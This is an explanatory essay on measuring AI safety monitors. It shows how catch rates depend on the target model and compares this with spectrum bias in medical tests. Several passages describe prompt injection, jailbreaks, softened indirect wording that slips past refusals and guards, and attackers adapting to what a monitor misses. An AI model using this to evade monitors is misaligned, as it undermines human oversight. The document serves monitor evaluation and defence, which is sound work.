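# Separating a safety monitor's performance from the vulnerability of the model it watches

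## Why a monitor's score depends on the model behind it

A safety monitor is a separate system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags whatever it classifies as harmful. Some monitors only alert a human reviewer, while others, which engineers call guards, block what they flag. The monitored model, called the target model, is usually a large language model like those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its developers have already trained it to refuse harmful requests. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call that training brittle, and the monitor is there for cases where it fails.

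Researchers usually evaluate a monitor by assembling a set of harmful cases and measuring its catch rate, the share of those cases it flags. The catch rate depends on the target model as well as the monitor, enough that the worse of two monitors can get the higher score.

### Where a monitor can sit

The simplest place for a monitor is in front of the model, where it reads each request first. Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to sort text into safe and unsafe, often does this job. The same kind of classifier can also read the response before the user sees it. *guardscope* (2026), a study of runtime controls on AI agents, describes toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails that chain checks on both requests and responses. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that too. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for such models, scores 18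 guards separately on the prompt, the reasoning and the final response.

Monitors have more to watch when the model is an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools to open files, send emails and run commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two monitors for the company's coding agent. One scans whatever the tools return, such as a web page, for planted instructions that could hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection. The other checks actions with real potential for damage before they run. This second monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's prose, so the agent cannot persuade the monitor to allow an action.

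A monitor can also skip the text and read the target model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each word. It usually does this with a probe, a small classifier trained on examples to turn those numbers into a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe adds very little computation because the target model computes its activations anyway, whereas a second language model as capable as the first could double the total. Their employer, Google DeepMind, now runs such probes in Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks.

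### Catch rate, false-positive rate, threshold and AUROC

Whatever it reads, a monitor ends up either flagging a case or letting it pass, and the case is in truth either harmful or harmless. That makes a two-by-two table. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful cases and 1,000 harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 980 |

The catch rate, also called sensitivity in medicine and recall in machine learning, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. The false-positive rate is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Each rate is calculated from a single column of the table, so adding more harmless cases of the same sort does not change either rate. At a 2% false-positive rate, a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 20,000 of them.

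Most monitors give each case a score and flag those at or above a threshold the operator picks. If three harmful cases score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1, a threshold of 4 catches all three harmful cases but wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones. A threshold of 7 flags nothing harmless but misses one harmful case. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 22 language models as monitors and found a similar tradeoff, with models that missed less tending to raise more false alarms. The same tradeoff appears between the two stages of Claude Code's action monitor. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. After a slower check re-examined everything the filter flagged, false positives fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

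To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The seven cases above make 12 such pairs, and the harmful case scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Because the AUROC averages over every false-positive rate, including rates too high for any operator to accept, it can make a monitor look much better than it would be in use. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested a probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 on indirectly worded harmful requests. With the threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts, the probe caught only 45% of those requests.

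This is why studies usually quote a catch rate at a stated false-positive rate, but the stated rate varies widely. Karne allows 1%, Pramod and colleagues allow anything under 10%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of monitors that read request and response together, allows only 0.1% of ordinary chats. Catch rates measured at false-positive rates up to a hundredfold apart are hardly comparable, even when the target model is the same.

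### Three denominators

A catch rate is the number of harmful cases the monitor flagged divided by a total, and studies differ on what they count in that total.

Many evaluations calculate a monitor's catch rate over all harmful inputs, whatever the target model would have done with them. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests guards for robots and similar systems, reports the complement of such a rate, a bypass rate: the fraction of unsafe episodes in which the guard never steps in. A catch rate over all harmful inputs measures how well the monitor recognises them. If the monitor reads only the request, the rate also has the advantage of being the same whichever model is behind the monitor, provided the requests are the same. The drawback is that catching a request the model would have refused anyway counts as much as a catch that prevented harm.

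Karne counts only the inputs on which the unguarded model fails. The resulting conditional catch rate measures how much of this particular model's harmful behaviour the monitor would remove. It takes more work to obtain, since somebody has to run the model without the monitor and judge what it does. Which inputs count also depends on the number of responses drawn, because language models answer the same request differently from one try to the next. Karne drew eight responses to each request and counted the request as answered if any complied, so more requests would qualify with more draws.

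The remaining option is to count harmful events that occurred in use, and to ask how the monitor does on the harm a deployed system really produces. The 17% miss rate for Claude Code's action monitor is of this kind. It comes from 52 dangerous actions that the agent attempted in real sessions at Anthropic, which employees either refused at the time or flagged later. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the same monitor missed 5.7%. The real cases are plainly closer to what one wants to know about, but there are few of them, and each is in the set only because somebody noticed it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes this complaint about OpenAI, which reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, a perfect score on what they noticed means little. (Medicine has a related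 worry, verification bias, in which the test's own result influences whose condition gets checked.)

The model's behavior can also determine whether a case counts as harmful or harmless. Pramod and colleagues include 947 transcripts in which an agent reads a planted instruction and ignores it. They label these harmless, reasoning that an attacker's message does harm only if the agent carries it out. They therefore count a flag on one of these transcripts as a false alarm, whereas a study of all harmful inputs would count it as a correct detection. The planted text appears in both harmful and harmless transcripts, so it makes sense that monitors judging the content that reached the agent had an AUROC of 0.52 on these attacks, while monitors judging the agent's action reached 0.99.

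### The same monitor behind two models

An invented example shows how much a monitor's conditional catch rate can depend on the model. A monitor catches 90% of blatant failures, such as an agent emailing a customer database to a stranger, and 30% of subtle ones, such as an agent slipping an insecure line of code into a long program. An evaluator makes 1,000 attack attempts on each of two models, lets every failure run to completion, and then checks which failures the monitor flagged.

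| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant failures | 400 | 20 |
| Subtle failures | 100 | 80 |
| Blatant failures caught (90%) | 360 | 18 |
| Subtle failures caught (30%) | 30 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 390 of 500 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Leaks | 110 | 58 |

The monitor catches 90% of blatant failures and 30% of other failures. If *b* is the blatant share of a model's failures, the monitor's overall catch rate is 0.9*b* + 0.3(1 − *b*), or 0.3 + 0.6*b*. The same monitor therefore scores 78% on model A, where *b* = 0.8, and 42% on model B, where *b* = 0.2. Yet model B has about half as many leaks, which are failures the monitor does not flag, so it is the safer system for the people those failures affect. An evaluator could get any score from 30% to 90% out of this monitor by choosing the model.

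The number of leaks also depends on the model's susceptibility, which is the share of attempts on which it does the harmful thing with no monitor present. Leaks per attempt equal susceptibility times the miss rate, which is 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.11 for model A and 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.058 for model B. Readers can't calculate this from a published catch rate unless the susceptibility is published too.

Suppose a rival firm builds a monitor that is better at both jobs, catching 95% of blatant failures and 40% of subtle ones, and tests it behind model B. It catches 19 of the 20 blatant failures and 32 of the 80 subtle ones, for a score of 51%. The weaker monitor scored 78% behind model A, so a buyer who saw only the two scores would choose the wrong monitor.

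The 42% figure accurately describes how the original monitor performs behind model B, and whoever operates model B should want to know it. But it is a mistake to apply that figure to another model, or to rank monitors by figures from different models. The separate rates of 90% and 30% might carry over to another model, which is why standardisation, a method from epidemiology, starts from such rates and applies them to one agreed mix of cases.

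The example assumes that monitors do worse on subtle failures and that safer models fail subtly. Both assumptions have some support. Yang and colleagues found that their monitors missed explicit safety violations least, and often missed cases in which a misleading cue had steered a model's answer. The model in Karne's main experiments refused nearly every harmful request when it was worded bluntly, but answered about half of the same requests when they were worded indirectly. Safety training of that sort removes the failures that are easy to catch, so the monitor is tested on the harder ones.

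### How the model enters the score

In the example, the model affects the monitor's score only by determining which cases are counted. A conditional catch rate counts only the requests that succeed against the target model, and these are not a random sample. Karne tested seven monitors, and all of them did worse on the requests the model answered than on those it refused.

The model also refuses some attacks itself, so a system's overall record combines those refusals with the guard's blocks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a prompt-injection test that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. With no guard, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time against recent Claude models. With each company's own guard switched on, the rates were 5.83% and zero. OpenAI's guard stopped more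 than two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it, while Anthropic's had almost none left to stop. The guarded rates alone would still make Anthropic's guard look better, because they also reflect the models' own refusals.

A guard that blocks nothing can also look effective if the model behind it rarely complies with harmful requests. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, rendered harmful requests as images, which text-only guards cannot read, and two such guards blocked none of 100. With no guard, Pixtral-12B complied with 60% of these requests, but Qwen3-VL-8B complied with only 6%, so a system built on Qwen3-VL-8B would look well defended.

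A monitor's score also depends on how visible the model's failures are. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied cases in which a misleading hint had influenced open-weight reasoning models. In 55.4% of the cases where a model openly acknowledged the influence, it did so in its reasoning but not in its final answer, so a monitor that read only the answer would miss it. For two of the models, the share was above 90%. Longer written reasoning is generally easier to monitor, according to earlier work that *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) draws on, so a model that reasons briefly may give the same monitor less evidence.

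A probe depends even more closely on the target model, because it reads that model's internal activations. A text guard can move from one model to another without retraining, but *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe is tied to the internal geometry of one version of one model. Its score therefore describes the probe and that model version together.

### The parallel with diagnostic tests

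Doctors have known for decades that diagnostic tests have a similar problem. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) defines sensitivity, the medical term for catch rate, as the probability that a person with the disease tests positive. It explains that sensitivity varies with the people tested because advanced disease is easier to detect, while mild disease gives results near the cut-off, where errors are most likely. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) gives an example much like models A and B. The same experienced pathologists examined stomach biopsies from Portugal and Mozambique for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, and a DNA test established who was infected. The pathologists found the bacterium in 100 of 104 infected Portuguese patients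 (96.2%) but only 63 of 95 infected Mozambicans (66.3%), probably because the Mozambican infections were milder. Using the Portuguese figure as the test's sensitivity in Mozambique would be an example of spectrum bias. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* points out that the usual definition of sensitivity doesn't prevent this error, because it refers to individuals who have the disease without specifying which population they come from.

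## Spectrum bias in medical tests

Doctors long treated this gap in the definition as harmless. According to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*, Ledley and Lusted, early advocates of probability theory in diagnosis, held that sensitivity and specificity depend on the biology of the disease and not on the population. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative, or one minus the false-positive rate.) This belief was convenient because, if both rates are properties of the test, one hospital can measure them and doctors everywhere can use them, adjusting only for how common the disease is among their own patients.

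Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests had proved worthless after initial optimism. They found that some studies had recruited too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. In others, the person reading the test already knew the diagnosis, or the person making the diagnosis already knew the test result, so one could influence the other. In the title, "spectrum" refers to the range of patients and "bias" to this lack of independence. Later writers combined the two words into "spectrum bias", a phrase that Usher-Smith and colleagues note the 1978 paper never used.

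### The antigen that found advanced cancer

One of the two disappointments in the 1978 paper was the test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that bowel tumours often release into the blood. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, report that early researchers found raised levels in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower levels in healthy people and people with several other conditions. This sensitivity of 97% made the test look promising even for screening. Later studies included patients with earlier-stage cancers and compared them with patients who had other cancers or gut disorders. The test's accuracy fell so far that doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening, and kept it only for monitoring patients with known bowel cancer.

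Earlier cancers lower a test's measured sensitivity, and sicker comparison patients lower its measured specificity. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, explain that a study of the "sickest of the sick" overstates sensitivity but not specificity, while a study whose controls are the "wellest of the well" overstates specificity but not sensitivity. Leaving out ambiguous patients inflates both.

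Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, measured the antigen outside the hospital, in blood samples from 956 elderly people in Busselton, Western Australia. Forty-four tested positive. Over the next four years, 6 of the 44 died of cancers associated with the antigen, and 18 of the 912 who had tested negative developed them. The test had therefore picked out 6 of the 24 people with these cancers, or 25%. That isn't quite a sensitivity, since some of the tumours may not have existed when the people gave blood. Fifteen of the 44 positives were heavy smokers, and smoking can raise the antigen without any cancer.

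*Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers*, which pools later studies, puts the antigen's sensitivity for colorectal cancer at 53% and its specificity at 86%. The old problem persists in a 2026 meta-analysis of the same antigen, *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, which lists among its limitations that some studies used healthy controls and others used patients with benign bowel disease.

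### The dipstick in two groups of patients

The antigen results came from different laboratories, decades and kinds of patient. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, Lachs and colleagues (1992) compared patients who had the same test in the same setting. They studied 366 consecutive adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic whose clinicians had ordered a urine test to diagnose or rule out a urinary tract infection. Before the test, the clinician recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff who did not know the estimate then tested the urine with a dipstick, a strip that reacts to an enzyme from white blood cells and to nitrite, which many bacteria produce. Either reaction counted as positive. A urine culture with more than 100,000 bacterial colonies per millilitre counted as a true infection.

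The 107 patients whose estimated probability was above 50% had many typical symptoms, and the dipstick's sensitivity among them was 92% (95% confidence interval 82% to 98%). Among the other 259 patients it was 56%, with a published interval of 3% to 79%. That interval is so lopsided that its lower limit may be a misprint, but even as printed it does not overlap the interval for the first group.

Milder infections are one explanation for the dipstick's lower sensitivity in patients with few symptoms. Consistent with this, *Sensitivity of the dipstick in detecting bacteremic urinary tract infections* reports that the dipstick caught 96.9% of infections that had reached the bloodstream in hospital patients aged 65 or over, compared with an earlier estimate of 82% for older adults with presumed infections. However, the same study notes that doctors have trouble telling an infection from bacteria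 that cause no symptoms. Some of the dipstick's "misses" in patients with few symptoms may therefore be errors in the reference standard, the procedure researchers use to determine who is infected.

Such errors distort a test's apparent sensitivity more where infection is rare. Suppose a dipstick catches 90% of infections and gives a false alarm in 10% of other patients, while the culture finds every infection but is also positive in 5% of uninfected people. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 are infected, the culture counts 145 infections, and the dipstick flags about 95 of them, for an apparent sensitivity of 65%. If 500 of the 1,000 are infected, the apparent sensitivity is 86%, even though the dipstick and the severity of the infections are the same. The gap that Lachs and colleagues found is wide enough that severity probably accounts for a good part of it, but their design cannot separate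 the effect of severity from that of errors in the culture.

Specificity can also vary, often in the opposite direction. *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the urine dipstick test*, a study in Kenyan hospitals, found that sensitivity was higher in inpatients than in outpatients (69.2% vs. 62.7%), but specificity was lower (60.4% vs. 73.9%). Inpatients without a urinary infection are more likely than outpatients without one to have another condition that could make the strip react.

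A single overall sensitivity does not show how sensitivity varies between patient groups. The table below applies approximate rates from the 1992 study to two invented clinics, each with 80 infected patients.

| | Infections caught, typical symptoms | Infections caught, few symptoms | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 55 of 60 | 11 of 20 | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| Clinic 2 | 18 of 20 | 34 of 60 | 52 of 80 (65%) |

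As with models A and B, only the mix of cases differs. Neither overall figure is right for an individual patient. The 83% figure, for example, is too low for a patient with typical symptoms and much too high for one without them. Willis (2008) makes this complaint in *Spectrum bias* on behalf of general practitioners, who must judge a test for one patient at a time, while most studies give them weighted averages across broad populations. Good studies recruit consecutive patients, which makes the average correct for that clinic but not necessarily for the next one.

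### How much study design inflates accuracy

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, looked for the effect in 184 studies of 218 medical tests. To compare different tests, they used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. A monitor that catches 80 of 100 harmful cases and wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 harmless ones has a diagnostic odds ratio of (80/20) ÷ (20/980), or 196. The relative diagnostic odds ratio divides the typical value in studies with a given design flaw by the value in studies of the same test without it. A result above 1 means the flawed studies report better accuracy.

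*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* compares these results with those of a larger 2006 follow-up, which covered 487 studies in 31 meta-analyses. In the 1999 data, studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately had a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 3.0 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). In the follow-up, studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had a ratio of 4.9.

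A ratio of 3 multiplies a test's diagnostic odds ratio by 3, not its accuracy. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 raises both percentages to about 87%, if they stay equal. Multiplying it by 4.9 instead raises both to about 90%. The miss rate and the false-positive rate would then each appear to fall from 20% to about 10%, even though the test had not improved.

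The larger figure is also less certain. It rests on five studies in two meta-analyses, and its confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so on its own it does not rule out that the design makes no difference. The meta-analysis of a laboratory test for a class of bacterial infection showed severe inflation, while the meta-analysis of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse showed much less. Overall, there is decent evidence for the direction of the error but poor evidence for its size.

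Simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues show why the bias runs in the expected direction. Each simulated person had a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and counted as diseased if it was 7 or more. The test measured this value with some error. When 20% of people were diseased and the values followed a single bell curve, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the values formed two separate peaks, as they might if a researcher recruited sick people from a hospital and healthy people from the community, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. Disease was equally common in both simulations, but the second had few people near the cut-off for the test to misclassify.

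Patient selection can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 follow-up, studies that selected patients by referral for the test had about half the diagnostic odds ratio of studies that selected them by symptoms. One possible reason is that doctors treat obvious cases without ordering the test and don't refer people who are obviously healthy, which leaves the patients who are hard to diagnose.

And in some cases the design hardly matters. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of a genetic test, dropped the four studies that had used controls nobody suspected of having the disease. The remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, not materially different from the full set. A test that looks for the bacterium's own DNA has little reason to react to other back problems, so replacing healthy controls with sick ones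 costs it little. (With only five studies, the interval for sensitivity still ran from 59% to 92%.)

According to the radiology review, errors that push sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions can cancel out in the diagnostic odds ratio. A test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity has the same ratio, 21, as one with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A relative diagnostic odds ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a design flaw does no harm.

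### Bias or effect

Mulherin and Miller (2002), in *Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?*, objected to the word "bias" and proposed "spectrum effect" instead. If a dipstick detects 92% of infections in one group and 56% in another, both numbers are correct, and a doctor would want to know about the difference. Mulherin and Miller asked researchers to report sensitivity, specificity and related measures separately for each subgroup. They saw sample size as the main obstacle, because dividing the patients into subgroups leaves fewer for each estimate.

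They are right about the dipstick, but the word "bias" is still useful. An estimate is biased when it is systematically wrong about what it is supposed to describe. The 92% is accurate for patients with typical symptoms, but it is wrong when quoted for everyone whose urine is tested. A study of advanced cancers and healthy volunteers is harder to defend, because no clinic has that mix of patients. Its result may be correct for the people in the study, but it is a biased estimate of the test's accuracy in practice.

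Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the consequences of the error with an invented example. A family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10% of whom have a bacterial infection. One study, which compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, reports 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. With those figures, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of having a bacterial infection. Another study, in the general population, reports 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the chance to 50% and makes the case for antibiotics much weaker.

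Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define the terms differently. They call any variation in sensitivity or specificity an effect, and call it a bias only if it also changes the likelihood ratios, the factors by which a test result multiplies the odds of disease. The factor is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate for a positive result, and the miss rate divided by specificity for a negative result. In data on 1,781 women who had cervical smears, age changed the smear's sensitivity or specificity but did not detectably change the likelihood ratios.

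This distinction is useful because it depends on whether the variation would change a diagnosis, but it can only be a matter of degree. The two likelihood ratios together determine sensitivity and specificity, so neither rate can change unless at least one ratio also changes. In this sense, an "effect" without a "bias" is a change too small to matter or too small for the study to detect.

Subgroup figures help only if the doctor can tell which subgroup a patient belongs to. Lachs and colleagues sorted their patients by what a clinician knew before the test, so another clinician could do the same. But doctors learn a tumour's stage only after diagnosis, so a screening programme that published a sensitivity for each stage would still need to estimate how many early and late cancers the screened population contains.

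### Sensitivity and prevalence

The calculation of sensitivity does not use prevalence (how common a disease is). *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 tutorial, still tells readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable" for practical purposes, and mentions the exceptions only in parentheses.

Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, checked this against 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses, excluding those that had recruited sick and healthy people separately. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into four groups by prevalence. The odds that a test caught a true case were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence group as in the lowest, and the odds that it correctly cleared a person without the disease were 0.47 times as high. A test with 80% sensitivity and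 90% specificity in the lowest group would therefore have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity in the highest.

The most likely link is the kind of patient. A specialist clinic sees more disease than a family doctor does, and its cases are more advanced, which raises sensitivity. Its patients without the disease were still ill enough to be referred, which lowers specificity. Murad and colleagues acknowledge other possibilities, including errors in the reference standard and differences in the threshold for a positive result. The threshold is a strong alternative explanation, since a clinic that calls a result positive more readily will also have higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Earlier work on 23 meta-analyses, which they cite, also found lower specificity but no consistent pattern in sensitivity.

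So prevalence is a warning sign more than a cause. A reader who finds that a study's patients had the disease five times as often as their own should suspect that the patients differed in other ways too. Few reviewers pass the warning on: only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews behind these data discussed spectrum as a possible influence on accuracy. (STARD, a reporting standard for diagnostic studies, asks researchers to describe the severity of disease in their patients.)

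### What carries over to monitors

A test set that pairs blatant attacks with ordinary harmless text has the same design as a study that compares severe cases with healthy controls. The blatant attacks raise the monitor's catch rate, and the ordinary text keeps its false-positive rate low. The equivalent of the heavy smokers in Busselton is harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a toxicologist's question about a poison or a security engineer's notes on a software flaw. If a monitor was not tested on such text, its false-positive rate in a hospital or a security firm may be much higher than the published rate.

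The target model's own refusals act like referral, because they leave the monitor with the harder requests. Under the distinction above, the monitor's conditional catch rate on those requests reflects a spectrum effect if the evaluator reports it for that model, and a bias if someone quotes it for the monitor in general.

Evaluators can report catch rates by type of attack, as Mulherin and Miller recommended for patients, but whoever runs the monitor is usually in the position of the cancer screener. Subtle attacks are the ones that people are least likely to notice, so the operator cannot easily tell what share of the real attacks they make up. (Checking only the cases that the monitor flags makes this worse, by verification bias.)

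Medicine also has a population to sample from. Lachs and colleagues could take the next 366 suitable patients, whereas evaluators of AI systems often have to write or collect their own cases, and can make them as hard as they like. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, call their benchmark of 50 difficult scans "deliberately spectrum-biased". The best of the five AI models they tested scored 30%, against 83% for radiologists. Those scores compare the models and radiologists on hard scans, but don't measure how often either would be wrong in ordinary work. A catch rate measured on deliberately difficult attacks has the same limitation.

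The biggest difference is that attackers adapt to the monitor, whereas a tumour does not release less antigen because a laboratory measures it. An attacker whose blunt requests fail will try indirect ones and keep whichever wording gets through. The monitor therefore changes the mix of attacks it faces, and a catch rate that was accurate at release can be an overestimate within weeks. Reporting by subgroup does not fully protect against this, because attackers also look for wording that works within a subgroup. A monitor may catch 60% of the indirect requests in a test set but far fewer of those people send after learning what it misses.

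## Seven monitors scored on the requests a model answers

A monitor can miss the requests that matter most even when nobody is trying to get past it, and a catch rate over all harmful requests can hide this.

CeSIA's *Metrics Description* explains how the French AI safety organisation scores monitors on BELLS, its 2025 benchmark. A quarter of the score is the catch rate on harmful requests put directly, a quarter is the catch rate on those disguised with a jailbreak (a trick for getting round safety training), and half is the share of harmless requests the monitor does not flag. The score does not depend on how a target model would respond to the requests. In the discussion under *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the post that presented the results, a commenter asked instead for the catch rate on very harmful questions "that the policy [the target model] answers", at a very low false-positive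 rate on real traffic. The reply from the BELLS side addressed the commenter's other points but not this one.

Karne made very nearly that measurement in September 2026. The harmless prompts came from real traffic, although the harmful ones came from benchmarks.

### Three wordings of 647 requests

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and produced each one at three levels of explicitness, or how directly the wording states the aim. The indirect version only implies the aim, often through a hypothetical, a story or a third party. The direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version adds charged words or an open admission of harm. One version in each set is the benchmark's own wording, and the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote the other two. Only 14 of the original requests were indirect, so Claude wrote the other 633 indirect versions. Two judge models checked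 that the request stayed the same across each set. Two people also checked 100 of the sets and judged that it did in 97 and 100 of them respectively.

The target model was Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google. It responded eight times to each version of a request, and a judge model labelled each response as complying, refusing or deflecting. Deflecting means engaging with the topic without giving anything usable. A request counted as answered if at least one of the eight responses complied. Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests in their indirect wording, 71 in their direct wording and 12 in their blunt wording. The flipped requests are the 344 for which it refused or deflected the blunt version every time but answered a softer version.

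Softening the wording of a request rarely made the model's answer less harmful. Karne tested whether the indirect requests were just milder ones, which the model may be right to answer, by having each answer graded against the original request instead of the softened one. Two automated graders agreed that the model gave at least one harmful answer to 297 of the 344 flipped requests (86%). Two human annotators, who did not know that the model might have seen a softer wording, reviewed a sample of 200 answers. One found that all 198 they rated gave the user what the original request asked for in usable form, and the other found the same for 194 of 200.

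Four of the seven monitors are text guards that read only the request: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reasons over a written policy before giving a verdict. The other three read Gemma's activations. Two of these are trained probes, a linear probe that looks at the request's last token (a word or part of one) and an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight. The third, Latent Guard, needs no training. It scores a request by whether its activations are closer to the average for 100 harmful prompts or for 100 harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and used the same threshold for all three wordings.

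### Catch rates on refused and answered requests

The gap matters most at the indirect level, where Gemma answered just over half of the requests.

| Monitor | Caught, of 307 refused | Caught, of 340 answered | Caught, of all 647 | AUROC | Leaks among 344 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 15% | 0.70 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 40% | 0.85 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 54% | 0.96 | 177 |
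| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 59% | 0.86 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 43% | 0.91 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 45% | 0.92 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 44% | 0.83 | 261 |

All seven monitors have this gap, but its size varies widely. Llama Guard 3 caught refused requests 6.4 times as often as answered ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard the ratio was only 1.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 to 1.3, so it may have hardly any gap at this level. It did have one at the direct level, where it caught 78% of refused requests and 39% of answered ones. Its figures are also noisy, because its scores bunch so close to the maximum that 17% to 25% of requests got a different verdict from one run to the next, and Karne took the majority of three runs. The paper's main results list 153 leaks for this monitor, while a threshold sweep lists 162 at the same setting.

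The monitors also rank differently on answered requests than on refused ones. The three that read activations have the highest catch rates on refused requests, but on answered requests they fall behind every text guard except Llama Guard 3. Someone choosing a monitor for Gemma based on refused requests would pick the attention probe, which catches fewer than half as many answered requests as gpt-oss-safeguard does.

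However, Gemma may answer the milder requests while the monitors flag the severe ones. To check, Karne split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Across the four text guards together, the ratio stayed above 1 in every category, ranging from 1.13 to 1.88. A simple difference between categories such as fraud and violence therefore doesn't explain the result, but a single category can include both petty and serious crimes. Comparing the same requests in two wordings is more convincing. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the 647 requests when they were worded indirectly and 94% when they were worded bluntly.

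### How refusals raise the overall rate

As with blatant and subtle failures, a monitor's overall catch rate is a weighted average, here of its rates on refused and answered requests:

overall rate = (share refused × rate on refused) + (share answered × rate on answered)

At the direct level, Gemma refused 89% of the requests and answered 11%. The linear probe caught 84% of the refused requests and 35% of the answered ones, so its overall catch rate was 0.89 × 84% + 0.11 × 35%, or 79%. The answered requests contribute about 4 of those 79 percentage points, so the probe would still score 75% if it missed all of them and caught the same share of refused requests.

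The more requests a model refuses, the less the answered ones count toward a monitor's overall score. At the blunt level, Gemma refused 98% of the requests, and Llama Guard 3 scored 94% overall while missing 6 of the 12 requests Gemma answered. Benchmarks run in their original wording have much the same problem. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 original requests, so the refused requests would carry about 91% of the weight in the overall score.

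The model's refusal rate therefore accounts for some of the pattern described in the paper's title. If a model refuses 89% of the requests, even a monitor that flags at random will make 89% of its catches on refused requests. The ratio between the catch rates on refused and answered requests is better evidence, because random flagging would give a ratio of 1. At the indirect level, where the numbers of refused and answered requests were nearly equal, about 85% of Llama Guard 3's catches were on refused requests. For gpt-oss-safeguard the share was about half, so the title's "mostly" is too strong for that monitor at that level.

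### AUROC, looser thresholds and stacking

Latent Guard's scores show how a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the requests that the model answers. Karne reports the harm reading behind those scores, measured in units of the spread among harmless prompts. At the indirect level, requests that Gemma answered average 1.2 on this scale, and only 10% of harmless prompts score above 1.1. An answered request with an average reading therefore outscores more than 90% of harmless prompts, which contributes to a high AUROC. But it is well below 2.1, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, so the monitor misses it. The refused requests, which average 3.1, raise the AUROC further.

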